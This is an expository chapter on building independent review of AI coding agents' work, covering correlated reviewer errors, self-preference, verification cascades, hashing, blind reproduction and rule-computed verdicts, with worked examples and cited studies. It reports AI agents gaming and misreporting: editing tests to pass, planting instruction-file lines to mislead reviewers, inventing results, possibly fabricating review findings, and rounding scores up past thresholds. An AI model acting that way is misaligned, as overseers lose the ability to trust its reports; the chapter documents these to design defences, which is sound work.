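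A reviewer that inherits write access to the project may repair a fault instead of reporting it, or edit a test to make it run. It then grades a version of the work that the author agent never submitted. Telling the reviewer not to edit anything is a weak safeguard, because a model can fail to follow the instruction. Soldani distinguishes such instructions from permission rules and sandboxes, which the software or the operating system enforces. Soldani also warns in the same handbook that scheduled routines in Claude Code run with every connected credential, so a nightly review set up this way could have far more access than it needs.

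Starting a new conversation with read-only access removes most of this inheritance, but the project folder may still contain text that the author agent wrote for other agents. Coding tools commonly read an instruction file from the folder when they start. If the author agent adds a line saying that the slow tests are unreliable, a new reviewer may act on it. For this reason, the grader in *sudo L7* ignores instruction files left in the workspace.

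## When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer can start a fresh conversation, use current data and run its checks in a clean container, and still approve faulty work because it overlooks what the author agent overlooked. Suppose the edited code in the bug-fix example fails on the night the clocks go back. The agent didn't think of that night, and none of the 212 tests covers it. A reviewer that doesn't think of it either will read the code, run the tests and find nothing wrong.

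The obvious remedy is a second reviewer, preferably a different model. How much it helps depends on how often both reviewers miss the same fault.

### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share $q$ of all faults. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, the quantity that Bara writes as $\rho$. For two yes-or-no events with the same rate, the correlation is

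$$r = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

and solving for the joint miss rate gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, together they miss 9% when their misses are unrelated, 19.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 30% at a correlation of 1. At 0.5, the second reviewer catches about a third of the faults the first one missed, although it catches 70% of faults overall.

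Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have no connection to each other. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for separately written programs. Their key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, was that some inputs are harder for programs to handle than others. Similarly, some faults are harder for reviewers to catch. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easy half of the faults and 55% of the hard half, for an average of 30%, and that their misses are independent within each half. Both reviewers then miss 0.25% of the easy faults and 30.25% of the hard ones. That is 15.25% of all faults, compared with 9% if their misses were independent across all faults.

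In general, if $\theta$ is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault, the joint rate is

$$E[\theta^2] = q^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

so any variation in difficulty raises it. In the example, the variance is 0.0625, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

A correlation of that size therefore doesn't prove that two models share training data or blind spots, and keeping the reviewers apart will not remove it. It helps to use a second reviewer that finds different faults difficult. If the second reviewer missed 55% of the faults that were easy for the first and 5% of the hard ones, both would miss only 2.75% of the faults, less than if their errors were independent.

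### Programs written separately

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and a vote decides the output. The usual argument for the method depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Without communicating with each other, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 tests. On a million random inputs, versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stressed that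 they had examined only this one assumption, so the experiment did not show that voting among versions is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

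Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs from several tools. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

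Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. A vote easily overrules such an outlier, but not a mistake that two of the three programs share, which is probably why the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. All the accepted programs from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, ran without a failure, so anyone who had known to choose Codex would not have needed a vote.

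Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates critical systems require.

### Wrong answers that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' mistakes by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Counting how often the models agree overall isn't enough, because two graders that pass everything agree every time, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

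When two models on the HELM leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across 71 models, compared with one third for random guessing. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. More worryingly, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing a reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

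When nearly all models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. On most of the questions that every model failed, though, the key was right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines how such correlations affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli applied the formula Bara uses for the effective number of independent reports. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an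 unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it gives the precision of an average of equally correlated measurements. It assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated and that all votes count the same. A second method without the equal-correlation assumption gave almost the same result for this panel. But the formula does not measure how often all the judges are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that pairwise correlations understate that rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics and coding questions. A team that needs at least one reviewer to notice a fault should directly count the faults that all of its reviewers miss.

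Kohli's panel of judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those. Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

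Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree on. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli tested older models on short classification questions, so the exact figures may not apply to reviewing code or documents.

### Whether a model favours its own work

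Self-preference means that a model rates its own output more highly than equally good output from elsewhere. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models can recognise their own text and favour it when they act as evaluators. To avoid this bias, many researchers now use a separate model as the judge.

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, since a strong model often writes better answers than weaker models do. To show a bias, researchers need an independent label of correctness. They can then compare how often the judge approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves other models' wrong answers.

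Kim and colleagues had such labels. They used the most accurate HELM model from each provider as a judge, marking the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when they came from the same provider. The "simply better" objection cannot explain this, because the researchers measured the inflation against the models' true accuracy. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as wrong.

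No judge in this test read another model's text, so the apparent favouritism came from shared mistakes alone, not from recognising a familiar style. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, that paper found that judges have an "affinity bias" towards similar models, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing the author's own model as reviewer with an equally capable one from another developer may therefore remove self-preference in the strict sense but leave much of the overrating.

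A 2025 experiment by Tsui controls for quality differently, by holding the error fixed. As Han (2026) summarises it in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output but caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Because the model and the error were the same in both cases, at least part of the problem lies in where the error appears, and a team might reduce it without changing models.

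### Several checks in a row

Teams can also run several checks in sequence and use only work that passes all of them. In a single-author preprint, Han calculates what such a chain achieves when its checks tend to miss the same errors.

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a check approves a particular piece of wrong work. It is low for obvious errors and high for subtle ones. A piece of wrong work passes $k$ checks with probability $\alpha^k$, so the share of all wrong work that passes is the average $m_k = E[\alpha^k]$. If a share $p_0$ of the work is correct to begin with, and correct work always passes, the share of approved work that is correct is

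$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}$$

Suppose half the work is correct and each check approves 30% of wrong work on average. The table shows how much of the approved work is wrong.

| Number of checks | Independent checks | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A single check performs the same in both columns, so testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem. The columns differ when checks are combined, because the first check removes the errors that such checks find easily. Later checks are left with the errors that earlier ones missed, and each removes less than the one before.

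Some errors may get past every check of this kind. If 10% of wrong work always passes, and half the work was correct at the start, at most 91% of the approved work will be correct, no matter how many checks there are. A faulty source that all reviewers share sets a similar limit.

Extra checks can do harm if they sometimes reject correct work. In one of Han's examples, a check approves on average 67% of correct work and 30% of wrong work. The share of approved work that is correct rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. This happens because more wrong answers than correct ones are almost certain to pass every check, so a long chain of checks selects for undetectable errors.

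These numbers come from distributions that Han chose, and the only data are simulated. Returns diminish whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, but the point at which extra checks become harmful depends on the particular numbers, so five isn't a recommended maximum.

### A reviewer with nothing to compare the code with

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that another problem would remain even if reviewers didn't resemble each other. A reviewer that receives only the code, with no independent statement of what it should do, has to infer the purpose from the code. It therefore checks the code against itself instead of against what the customer wanted. If the author agent misunderstood the task but implemented its misunderstanding neatly, the reviewer will see nothing wrong.

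Zietsman concludes that a reliable review needs a different model, to make shared errors less likely, and an external specification to check against. Zietsman proposes writing the requirements as executable examples, running these first, and leaving to AI reviewers only what the examples cannot cover, such as code structure.

Three small experiments test part of the argument. Each uses five short functions with one planted bug per function. In the first, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Claude found all five bugs in each of five attempts without a specification. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, because a reviewer brings its own knowledge of how leap years and page numbers work.

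In the second experiment, each function had a bug that broke a convention of a particular profession. Claude found three of the bugs every time and another in four out of five attempts. It never found the last, in a function that interpolated interest rates in a way that bond markets don't use. In the first version of this test, comments in the code described the right conventions. Zietsman removed them after realising that they served as a specification.

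The third experiment gave five more such bugs to four reviewers. The table shows in how many of five attempts each reviewer found the bug.

| Convention | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical code may come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
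| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Using a different model as the reviewer helped with the fuel reserve bug, which swapped the required minutes for jet and piston aircraft. Claude confidently defended the swapped values as the official rule, but Gemini caught the error. None of the four models noticed the faulty medical coding, even though it breaks a rule in published coding guidelines. No model could be expected to catch violations of a company's unpublished rules without seeing those rules.

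The executable examples caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman had written them to catch exactly those bugs. An ordinary specification might omit the relevant case or be wrong, or the author agent may have written it. If the agent in the earlier discount example wrote an executable specification, it would put its misreading there too. Someone other than the author agent has to write the specification, or at least check it against the customer's request.

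### One review from each model, or two from the same one

Song's experiment is a larger test of whether it helps to have a different model review the work. It used 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each. Song compared ten ways of reviewing them, running 90 sessions of each. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program matched their findings to the planted errors.

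When each model reviewed alone, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3% on the planted errors and Claude in a fresh session had 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so a weaker outside model offered no advantage. Claude gained little from the fresh session, since it scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the conversation that had produced it.

The main result concerns pairs of reviews. The comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews leaves out one artefact because a session failed.

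| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 twice, 29 artefacts | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, 29 artefacts | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair found 14 points more than two Claude reviews (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). Its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4.1 points (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3), which chance could explain. One GPT-5.4 review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from including a better reviewer, whether or not that reviewer makes different mistakes.

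The two models missed the same errors more often than they would have by chance. Claude missed 62.7% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses had been unrelated, about 36% of the errors would have been missed by both, but 43% were. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3. Some errors being harder to find than others could account for all of that correlation, as in the example with easy and hard faults. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

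Some features of the study make the 14-point gain less certain. The number of errors Claude found varied widely across three rounds (56, 37 and 29), and the published comparison uses one of the more favourable pairings. The matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that round were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Parts of the records of the same-model sessions are also doubtful. When Song recalculated the comparison on an older public dataset, adding a different model made no detectable difference.

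The experiment also bears on Zietsman's argument, because some reviewers saw the original request and others saw only the artefact. Withholding the request did not noticeably reduce the scores. GPT-5.4 went from 32.3% to 32.1%, and both Gemini models scored slightly higher without it. This doesn't refute Zietsman, because the request was a short prompt, not a detailed specification, and many of the planted errors, such as contradictions and false statements, are visible without one. But it shows that a reviewer can find plenty of faults from only the work and its own knowledge, and that adding the prompt is not enough to provide the external check Zietsman has in mind.

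### Why difference and ability are hard to separate

A new reviewer model may find different faults difficult to detect, but it may also be better or worse at reviewing overall. Song's three outside reviewers all differed in ability, and Claude wrote every artefact, so the data can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it wasn't Claude or because it was a good reviewer. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of models and data sources has a similar weakness, because Phi-4-mini was also the stricter model.

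Choosing reviewers of equal ability would help, but ability depends on the work. Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but a lower one on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Two models with the same overall score can therefore complement each other when each is better at a different kind of work. However, the findings on shared wrong answers suggest that a team that picks the strongest outside model may also be picking the one whose mistakes most resemble the author's.

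In a cleaner experiment, several models would write the work and each would review all of it. If GPT-5.4 is just a better reviewer, it should beat Claude at reviewing both models' work. If it helps for the reviewer to be a different model from the author, each model should do relatively worse on its own work.

Such an experiment would also need to use the models' natural mistakes. Claude introduced Song's errors on purpose, and Zietsman's bugs were planted too. An author that knows how to plant an error doesn't have a blind spot for it in the usual sense, so Han insists on measuring reviewers with errors that the author made unintentionally. An outside model might help more with those than it did in Song's experiment, because the author's own model is likely to miss some of them for the same reason it made them. In the bug-fix example, that means testing reviewers on patches that an agent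 believed to be correct, including the one that fails when the clocks go back.

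## Designing a review step that stays independent

The remedies for these failures can be combined into one review procedure. The evidence covers each step separately, so nobody knows how well the whole procedure works.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria before the work starts | The agent redefines the task to fit its result | A knowledgeable person's time |
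| Freeze the work under a hash | The reviewer checks one version and the user gets another | Seconds |
| Rebuild the work in a clean environment | Changes in the agent's workspace affect the checks | Computing time and a build that works anywhere |
| Withhold the claimed results | The reviewer repeats the claims or drifts towards them | Lost context |
| Have the reviewer run its own checks | The verdict rests on the agent's commands and examples | Minutes to days of computing |
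| Require evidence for each finding and have a program confirm it exists | The reviewer cites output or text that does not exist | Storage and some extra software |
| Compute the verdict by a fixed rule | The reviewer approves despite a serious finding | Less room for exceptions |
| Bind the verdict to the reviewed version | An old approval covers new changes | Repeated reviews |
| Allow "could not check" as an outcome | A check that never ran counts as a pass or a fault | More decisions for people |

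### Writing the criteria first

Before the agent starts on the bug, the developer writes down what will count as success. The steps in the bug report must no longer trigger the bug, and every test in the existing suite must still pass. The developer also decides that extra claims, such as the 18% speedup nobody requested, cannot block the fix but will stay out of the change description unless the reviewer confirms them.

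A criterion is useful only if someone can check it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who collected more than a thousand professional tasks for the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, required an evaluation specification before they admitted a task. A request to design a role-playing game with monsters, their example of an unsuitable task, gives a grader nothing definite to check. A request to reproduce a particular existing game is suitable because a program can compare the two games' maps, characters and events.

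Even a precise criterion can be wrong. Rana and Ivanov (2026) point out in *Anchor* that people often write a task's instructions, starting environment, reference solution and grader separately, so the four describe slightly different tasks. They cite a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, because the grader accepted empty responses.

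Rana and Ivanov instead generate all four parts from one formal specification of a business process. Their 300 tasks took about 40 hours of experts' time. As controls, they checked that doing nothing scored zero on every task and that the reference solution scored full marks. The method has its own common-cause failure, since a mistake in the specification reaches both the instructions and the grader, and both controls would still give the expected scores.

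For the bug fix, the do-nothing control takes a few minutes. The developer runs the old code, follows the steps in the bug report, and confirms that they trigger the bug. If the steps don't trigger it, an agent that changed nothing would meet the criterion.

### Freezing and rebuilding the work

When the agent reports that it has finished, a program calculates a cryptographic hash of the submission, which is a short string derived from the contents of the files. In practice, any change to the files produces a different string. Git, the version control system most software teams use, identifies every saved version of a project this way. Suppose the hash of the agent's submission begins with a41f.

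If test logs also record the hash, a program can detect that the agent made another edit after running its 212 tests, because the hash in the log will differ from the submission's.

A hash covers only the files that go into it. If the agent upgraded a library without recording the upgrade in the project, the hash a41f would stay the same. The review record therefore also needs to identify the criteria, the tests, the container image and the reviewer. Jarmak similarly ties each verdict to the versions of the artefact and the verifier and to the identity of the environment. In that scheme, a correction to failed work becomes a new candidate with its own identity, so an old verdict can't carry over to new code. The agent's own report can make the work ready for verification but can't mark it complete.

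The program then starts a fresh container from the original image, copies in a41f and builds it there. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 72 game-programming tasks, also disconnects the grading container from the network and uses grading files frozen beforehand. No language model takes part in the scoring. Replaying a submission with the same settings gives the same verdict, which makes disputes easy to settle.

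### Reproducing results without seeing them

The reviewer receives the criteria, the submission and the build instructions, but not the agent's closing message, reasoning or test log. It therefore doesn't receive the agent's claim of an 18% speedup. Its task is only to compare the new version's running time with the old one's.

Suppose an agent claims that its change made a program 18% faster. The reviewer times the old and new versions four times and measures improvements of 3%, 9%, 12% and 19%. If it knows about the claim, it may treat 19% as the good measurement and the others as noise, whereas otherwise it has no reason to prefer 19% to 3%. The reviewer is therefore asked to measure the improvement without being told the claim, and a program compares the two figures afterwards. The question has to specify either work per second or time taken, because a program that does 18% more work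 per second takes only about 15% less time.

Hiding a result from a reviewer achieves less when the reviewer can guess it. A reviewer asked whether the tests pass can guess that the hoped-for answer is "yes". Asking how many tests ran and which ones failed is better, because a reviewer that never ran the suite is unlikely to guess the number correctly.

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose blind reproduction for research. They would replace the usual paper with a structured folder that keeps the exact results separate from the claims, code and experimental plans. A verifying agent gets the code and a description of the method, but no access to the results.

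The agent starts with the most important claims, such as those that many others depend on. It tests each one on a small scale, with less data or shorter training, to see whether the claimed direction holds. For example, it might check whether method A still beats method B, but not by how much. The conference or journal sets a computing budget. If testing a claim would exceed it, the agent marks the claim as unverified and estimates how much computing the test would need.

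Liu and colleagues had agents attempt 150 reproduction tasks from 15 machine-learning papers. With harder tasks weighted more heavily, agents given the structured folder had a success rate of 64.4%, compared with 57.4% for agents given the paper and its code repository. The papers had already passed peer review, so many of the failures probably reflect the agents' limits rather than false claims. A reviewer's failure to reproduce a result therefore doesn't show that the result is wrong.

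The experiment was not fully blind. The prompts replaced the expected numbers with placeholders, but the structured folder still contained the results. The developers also have not yet built the isolated environment in their design. In three of the 30 runs, one with the structured folder and two with the paper, the agent made up results. Hiding the claimed number makes an invented result less likely to match it, but the reviewer still has to prove that it ran something.

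### Running checks the author did not choose

A reviewer that only reruns the agent's commands tests only the examples the agent chose. In one of Che and colleagues' tasks, the agent programs a character that has to climb low steps from any direction. In the public example, the character approaches a single step from one side. Code written to fit that example can fail in one of the graded scenarios, where the character comes from the opposite side and later meets a wall that is too high to climb.

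In 74.3% of the failed scenarios in Che and colleagues' experiments, the submitted code ran but broke a rule of the game, so running without an error is weak evidence of success. For the bug fix, the reviewer repeats the steps in the bug report with inputs the agent didn't choose, including dates around the night the clocks go back.

Che and colleagues apply the same principle to their own grader. Before they admit a task, a separate review agent reruns it in every scenario and with every random seed to check whether the grader gives the same results as before. Of roughly 200 task ideas, 122 got through construction, calibration and this review, and people then admitted 72. These counts don't show how many tasks the review agent rejected.

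Thorough checks can be slow or expensive when an agent has to operate the finished product. Che and colleagues report that one such judge, for web applications, costs $4.66 per sample, and that the judge in another benchmark can take up to two hours per game. For the bug fix, running the suite and timing both versions may take only minutes.

### Evidence that a program can confirm

For every question, the reviewer submits a finding and points to the evidence for it. The findings for a41f might look like this:

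| Question | Finding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the reported steps trigger the bug in the old version? | Yes | Run 1 | Control passed |
| Do they trigger it in the new version? | No, with any of 8 inputs | Run 2 | Met |
| Does every original test pass? | 211 pass and 1 fails | Run 3 | Unmet |
| How much less time does the new version take? | Between −2% and 21%, from 20 paired timings | Run 4 | Could not check |

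Each run number refers to a stored record of the command, its complete output, the time and the hash a41f. The program that executes the command writes this record. The reviewer can cite run 3 but can't write or edit its record.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check of this kind. It rates released AI agents by how well their developers engineered them for reliability and safety. Language models rate 40 capabilities, such as whether anything stops a run from continuing indefinitely, and quote the files that support each rating. A program then checks that the quotations appear in those files.

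This check catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may not support the rating. For the bug fix, a quoted test log may also be out of date, so the program also has to compare its hash with a41f. Someone still has to judge whether the output answers the question, which takes less time when the record points to the relevant lines.

A program should also do any other check that needs only a lookup. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 23 research folders and had a language model audit them. The model noticed all 23 claims that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. They attribute this difference to the model going through the folder claim by claim. A program can find both kinds of error by looking up every reference.

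### A review whose records could not prove it happened

Even when evidence is in the right file, its origin can be doubtful. Song found such a case in the records of the cross-model review experiment, which had 900 review sessions. For the 540 sessions with outside models, the records include the requested model's name, the call duration and a separate timestamp for each session. The other 360 ran through Claude Code, where the session that managed the reviews copied their findings into files. Those records contain no raw model output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp.

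Song then compared the findings with the scripts that had created the files. In one run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script. The managing session may have pasted real findings into the script to save them, or it may have edited the findings or written them itself. Without the raw output, nobody can tell which.

Song excluded this run from all analyses and describes the remaining records from Claude Code as unverified. A program that only looked for the findings in the files would have found them and reported no problem. To prevent this, the software that calls the reviewing model has to save the reply before another model can access it. Later summaries and tables can then link to the saved reply.

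### Computing the verdict from the findings

Once the reviewer has submitted its findings, a program computes the verdict. Let $s_i$ be the status of required criterion $i$. A simple rule is

$$V = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if any } s_i \text{ is unmet} \\ \text{could not check} & \text{if none is unmet but at least one is unchecked} \\ \text{approve} & \text{if every } s_i \text{ is met} \end{cases}$$

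The program also has to confirm that the findings cover every criterion the developer wrote at the start. Otherwise an empty list of findings would lead to approval, as it did in the release gate that passed when no checks had run. The verdict for a41f is "reject" because one of the original tests fails.

Liu and colleagues' audit shows why the reviewing model shouldn't also issue the verdict. The model listed faults, scored each folder from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and gave an overall grade. In 17 of the 23 cases, it rounded the average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance.

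The scores also didn't match the model's own findings. Each folder contained a planted claim in favour of an approach that the same folder listed as a dead end. The model flagged this as a critical fault in 22 of 23 cases. The rubric called for a score of 1 or 2 on the relevant dimension, but the model gave a 3 or 4 every time. Someone who read only the scores would have thought the fault was minor. Liu and colleagues recommend that models produce findings and that a program derive the scores and verdict from them. They propose this for a later version of the auditor, so they have no results for it yet.

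A fixed rule can also hide a serious fault if it averages everything. Rana and Ivanov give 25 of 100 points for obeying the business rules, 60 for finding the best plan and 15 for linking records correctly. If they added these up, a solution could break a rule and still score at least 75. Their grader therefore withholds the 75 points for planning and linking whenever a solution breaks an explicit rule.

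The reviewer can still misjudge whether a criterion is met, but each decision now has its own evidence, so someone can check it without redoing the whole review. The rule also makes the program reject a correct fix if the failing test is itself faulty. A person can then correct the test and start a new review, recording the change and the reason for it.

### When something changes after the review

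The agent finds and repairs the edit that broke the test, then submits a new version, whose hash begins with 9c07. The reviewer reruns all its checks because its results for a41f may not hold for the new code. All 212 tests now pass, and the program approves 9c07. Liu and colleagues propose a signed certificate for such cases, which lists the identity of the work, the level of checking, the time, a hash of the environment and the result for each claim.

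Even this approval can go out of date. If another developer merges a change to the same function an hour later, users will get a combination of the two changes that nobody has tested.

Zheng and colleagues simulated agents' proposed actions and also ran a live test, in which they measured the effect of late changes. The live test used a real database on one computer, with tasks such as restarting a failed job or publishing a snapshot. In 36 of 216 episodes, a separate program changed the database between the last check and the action.

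Every arrangement that relied only on model reviewers made the same 12 unsafe writes in these 36 episodes. An independent source of data didn't help, because every reviewer had read its data before the change. The reviewers needed a check when the write happened.

The researchers then tried a rule-based check that covered some of the safety conditions. It let through 16 unsafe writes when it ran as a separate step before the action. When it ran inside the database transaction, which prevents other programs from changing the data between the check and the write, it let through nine, all involving conditions that the rules didn't cover, such as a revoked approval. Checking every condition inside the transaction allowed no unsafe writes in the 216 episodes. Zheng and colleagues forced the late change in all 36 episodes, so the test doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

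They advise tying each decision to the exact proposal, the resource it affects, and the versions of the evidence and policy behind the decision. If any of these changes, the decision lapses. For the bug fix, the program that merges changes should confirm that the submission is still 9c07 and that the shared code is still the version the reviewer tested with. If the shared code has changed, the program must combine the submission with the current code, test the result, and hold other merges until it finishes.

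Repeating the full review after every merge can be impractical in a busy project. Vercel's largest repository, for example, receives over 400 pull requests a week, or about one every 25 minutes around the clock. A team could instead rerun the tests after each merge and repeat the model's review only when another change affects related code, but it would then miss some interactions between changes that look unrelated.

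### When the reviewer could not check

The reviewer times 9c07 on the same busy machine and again gets a range from 2% slower to 21% faster. This range is consistent with both the claimed speedup and no improvement, so the reviewer records "could not check" instead of marking the claim as met or false. Under the developer's original rule, the bug fix goes ahead, but its description doesn't mention the speedup.

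Software without this third status has to record a missing check as one of the other two. In Song's experiment, 14 calls to outside models failed. Five timed out or crashed, and nine returned output that the program couldn't read. The scoring software originally recorded all 14 as reviews that found no faults. Eight of them came from one of the ten review conditions, so the mistake made that condition look worse than it was. A review step that approves work when it finds no faults would have approved the work in all 14 cases.

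Naik and colleagues use a separate status when the evidence is insufficient. They rated 30 public agents from the agents' code and documentation, and left 12 without a definite level because the judges had not seen the necessary files. In such cases, their method gives a range of possible levels.

The selection of files also affected the levels that the judges did assign. When Naik and colleagues repeated the rating with the same files, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, compared with 11 of 22 when the selection changed. A review record should therefore list the files the reviewer saw, so others can tell whether two reviewers disagreed about the same evidence or looked at different evidence. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels, so these results are better evidence about consistency than about accuracy.

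Allowing "could not check" as an answer creates work for people. In a simulation, Zheng and colleagues added a rule-based check to Qwen3-4B's single check on independent data, and asked a person whenever the rule-based check was unavailable or the result unclear. This cut unsafe actions from 16.5% of proposals to 0.8%, but sent 56.2% of all decisions to a person. A controller that chose its checks according to the age and condition of the data allowed unsafe actions on 1.9% of proposals and sent 31.4% of decisions to a person. The researchers assumed that people always decide safely, so real results would probably be worse.

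If many reviews end this way for the same reason, a team should fix the cause. Timing the programs on a machine running nothing else would settle the speedup claim. Handing the same 20 timings to a person would not help, because that person would know no more than the reviewer.

### How much of the author's explanation to withhold

Withholding the agent's account may also deprive the reviewer of facts it needs. Suppose the agent replaced a date function because the library's maintainers plan to remove it. A reviewer that doesn't know this may report the replacement as an unrelated change, leaving the developer to deal with a false objection.

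Research has not established a general rule for how much to withhold from a reviewer. Hiding the closing message made little difference in Li's test on patches, but hiding the agent's reasoning made judges of browsing runs miss more real successes. In Song's experiment, neither a fresh session nor hiding the original request changed the scores much. Song did not test whether chance could explain the changes from hiding the request, and their pattern depends on how the failed sessions are scored.

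An experiment by Liu and colleagues on continuing earlier research illustrates the trade-off. Two agents tried to improve on a known solution to each of five programming and machine-learning tasks. Both had the solution's code and a description of it, but one also had notes on what earlier agents had tried and where they had failed. The agent with the notes made useful progress sooner on all five tasks.

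On two of them, however, the agent without the notes got the better final result. On one, it found a way to compress the input that wasn't in the notes, while the other agent kept to the design the notes recommended. When the researchers repeated the two tasks with an older model, the agent with the notes did better on both. The experiment had very few runs, and the agents were not reviewing anyone's work. Still, an author's notes could narrow a reviewer's search in the same way, by leading it towards problems the author had already considered.

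A team can reduce the conflict by separating background from claims about success. The reviewer needs the bug report, the build instructions and any constraints, such as the library versions the project must support. It doesn't need to know that the author agent considers the fix correct. Someone other than the author agent should confirm the background, because that agent may present its own judgements as facts about the project.

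The reviewer first completes its checks without the agent's explanation, and a program saves the findings with a hash so that any later change can be detected. The reviewer can then read the explanation and add findings or propose to withdraw some. A withdrawal needs evidence, just as a finding does. The agent's remark about the date function wouldn't be enough, but an announcement from the library's developers would.

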